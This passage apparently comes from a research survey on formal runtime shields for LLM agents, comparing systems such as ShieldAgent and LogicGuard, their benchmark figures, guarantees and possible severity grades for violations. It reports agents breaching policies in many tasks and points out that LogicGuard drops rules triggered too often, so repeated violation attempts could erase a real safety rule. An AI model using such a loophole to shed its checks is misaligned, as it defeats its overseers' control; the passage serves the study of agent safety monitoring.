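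*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also checks rules without solving a game. GPT-4o extracts LTL rules from policy documents, and training gives each rule a weight. For every action, the system estimates whether the relevant statements are true, then combines the weighted rules to judge the action safe or unsafe, so an action that breaks a single rule may still be allowed.

On a benchmark of web tasks, ShieldAgent classified about 91% of cases correctly, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Chen and colleagues also attached it to a working web agent and measured the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policies. This share rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site. Even with ShieldAgent, about half of the successful tasks on GitLab and a fifth of those on the map site broke a policy. The figures leave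 out unsuccessful tasks, so they don't show how much the checks reduced the agent's success rate.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one language model to act and another to read the finished runs and write new LTL rules. A program then blocks any action that breaks a current rule. On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The second model could study failed tasks and add rules for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from learning from failures on the same tasks. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. "Unsafe" here mostly means wasteful or impossible, such as trying to mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe.

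LogicGuard also deletes a rule if the agent triggers it too often. This helps when the second model has written a rule that is too strict, but an agent could also remove a real safety rule by repeatedly trying to break it.

The six systems therefore offer quite different guarantees, even when the labels are correct:

| System | Does it solve a game? | What holds by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and Sánchez | yes, against every change in the modelled surroundings | the robot's actions satisfy the specification |
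| Rothkopf and colleagues | yes, against every answer about the story that the assumptions allow | the instructions come in a permitted order |
| Anand and colleagues | yes, with the modelled tool results as the environment's moves | calls that the formal rules forbid do not run |
| Wang and colleagues | no | the chosen response follows whenever a rule's trigger and conditions apply |
| Chen and colleagues | no | nothing about compliance, because the verdict is an estimate |
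| Gokhale and colleagues | no | actions that break a current rule do not run |

Rule checkers can still be the better choice if every rule concerns a single action and the agent always has an acceptable alternative, because solving a game would then reveal no traps that the checker would miss. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that 85% of the agent safety benchmarks it examined had no concrete policies and relied on general goals or common sense. Where there were policies, exact checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, often by simple means. A system could enforce all of those and report no violations while its agent broke the other 26%.

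### Has anyone graded an agent by a game value?

None of these systems grades an agent by a game value, a bound on its gaps or its resilience, and most use counts instead. Rodríguez and Sánchez count violations, so crossing slippery ground at speed 4 counts the same as crossing it at speed 15. Anand and colleagues count successful tasks, so a run with a minor booking error and a run that installs dangerous software each count as one failure. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that verifies records of agents' runs, likewise measures compliance with procedures.

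Signal temporal logic comes closer to a severity grade. It applies to numerical signals such as speed, and, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, its value measures by how much a property holds or fails. For the rule "the speed is always at most 3", the value is the smallest difference between 3 and the robot's speed at any moment, so a negative value means a violation. But it ignores how long the violation lasts. A gap weight could add up the excess speed at each step until the robot complies again, and this can reverse the ranking:

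| Violation | Value in signal temporal logic | Gap weight |
|---|---|---|
| one step at speed 8 | −5 | 5 |
| three steps in a row at speed 5 | −2 | 6 |

The single fast step is worse by the first measure, and the longer violation is worse by the second. A working shield would prevent both violations, so such a grade could rank only the actions the model proposes.

ShieldAgent also scores each action by taking the estimated probability of the case in which the agent acts and subtracting that of the case in which it doesn't. Each probability grows exponentially with the total weight of the rules satisfied. If the two probabilities add up to 1 and acting breaks rules with a total weight of d that not acting would satisfy, the score is −tanh(d/2). This is −0.76 for d = 2, −0.96 for d = 4 and almost exactly −1 for d = 10, so the score hardly separates the most serious violations. Training also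 sets the weights to distinguish safe from unsafe examples. A high weight means that a rule helps to tell them apart, but doesn't necessarily mean that breaking it does great harm.

MENTOR already records most of what a gap weight would need, because it tracks which duties are open. In one of its tasks, an agent that installs software has to archive a security report before it finishes. We could call a prefix compliant when no duty is open and give every tool call weight 1. The heaviest gap would then be the longest series of calls during which at least one duty was open, so the grade would measure only delay. An agent that archived the report straight after the installation would get a better grade than one that did so 20 calls later, although both complete the task and get the same score today.
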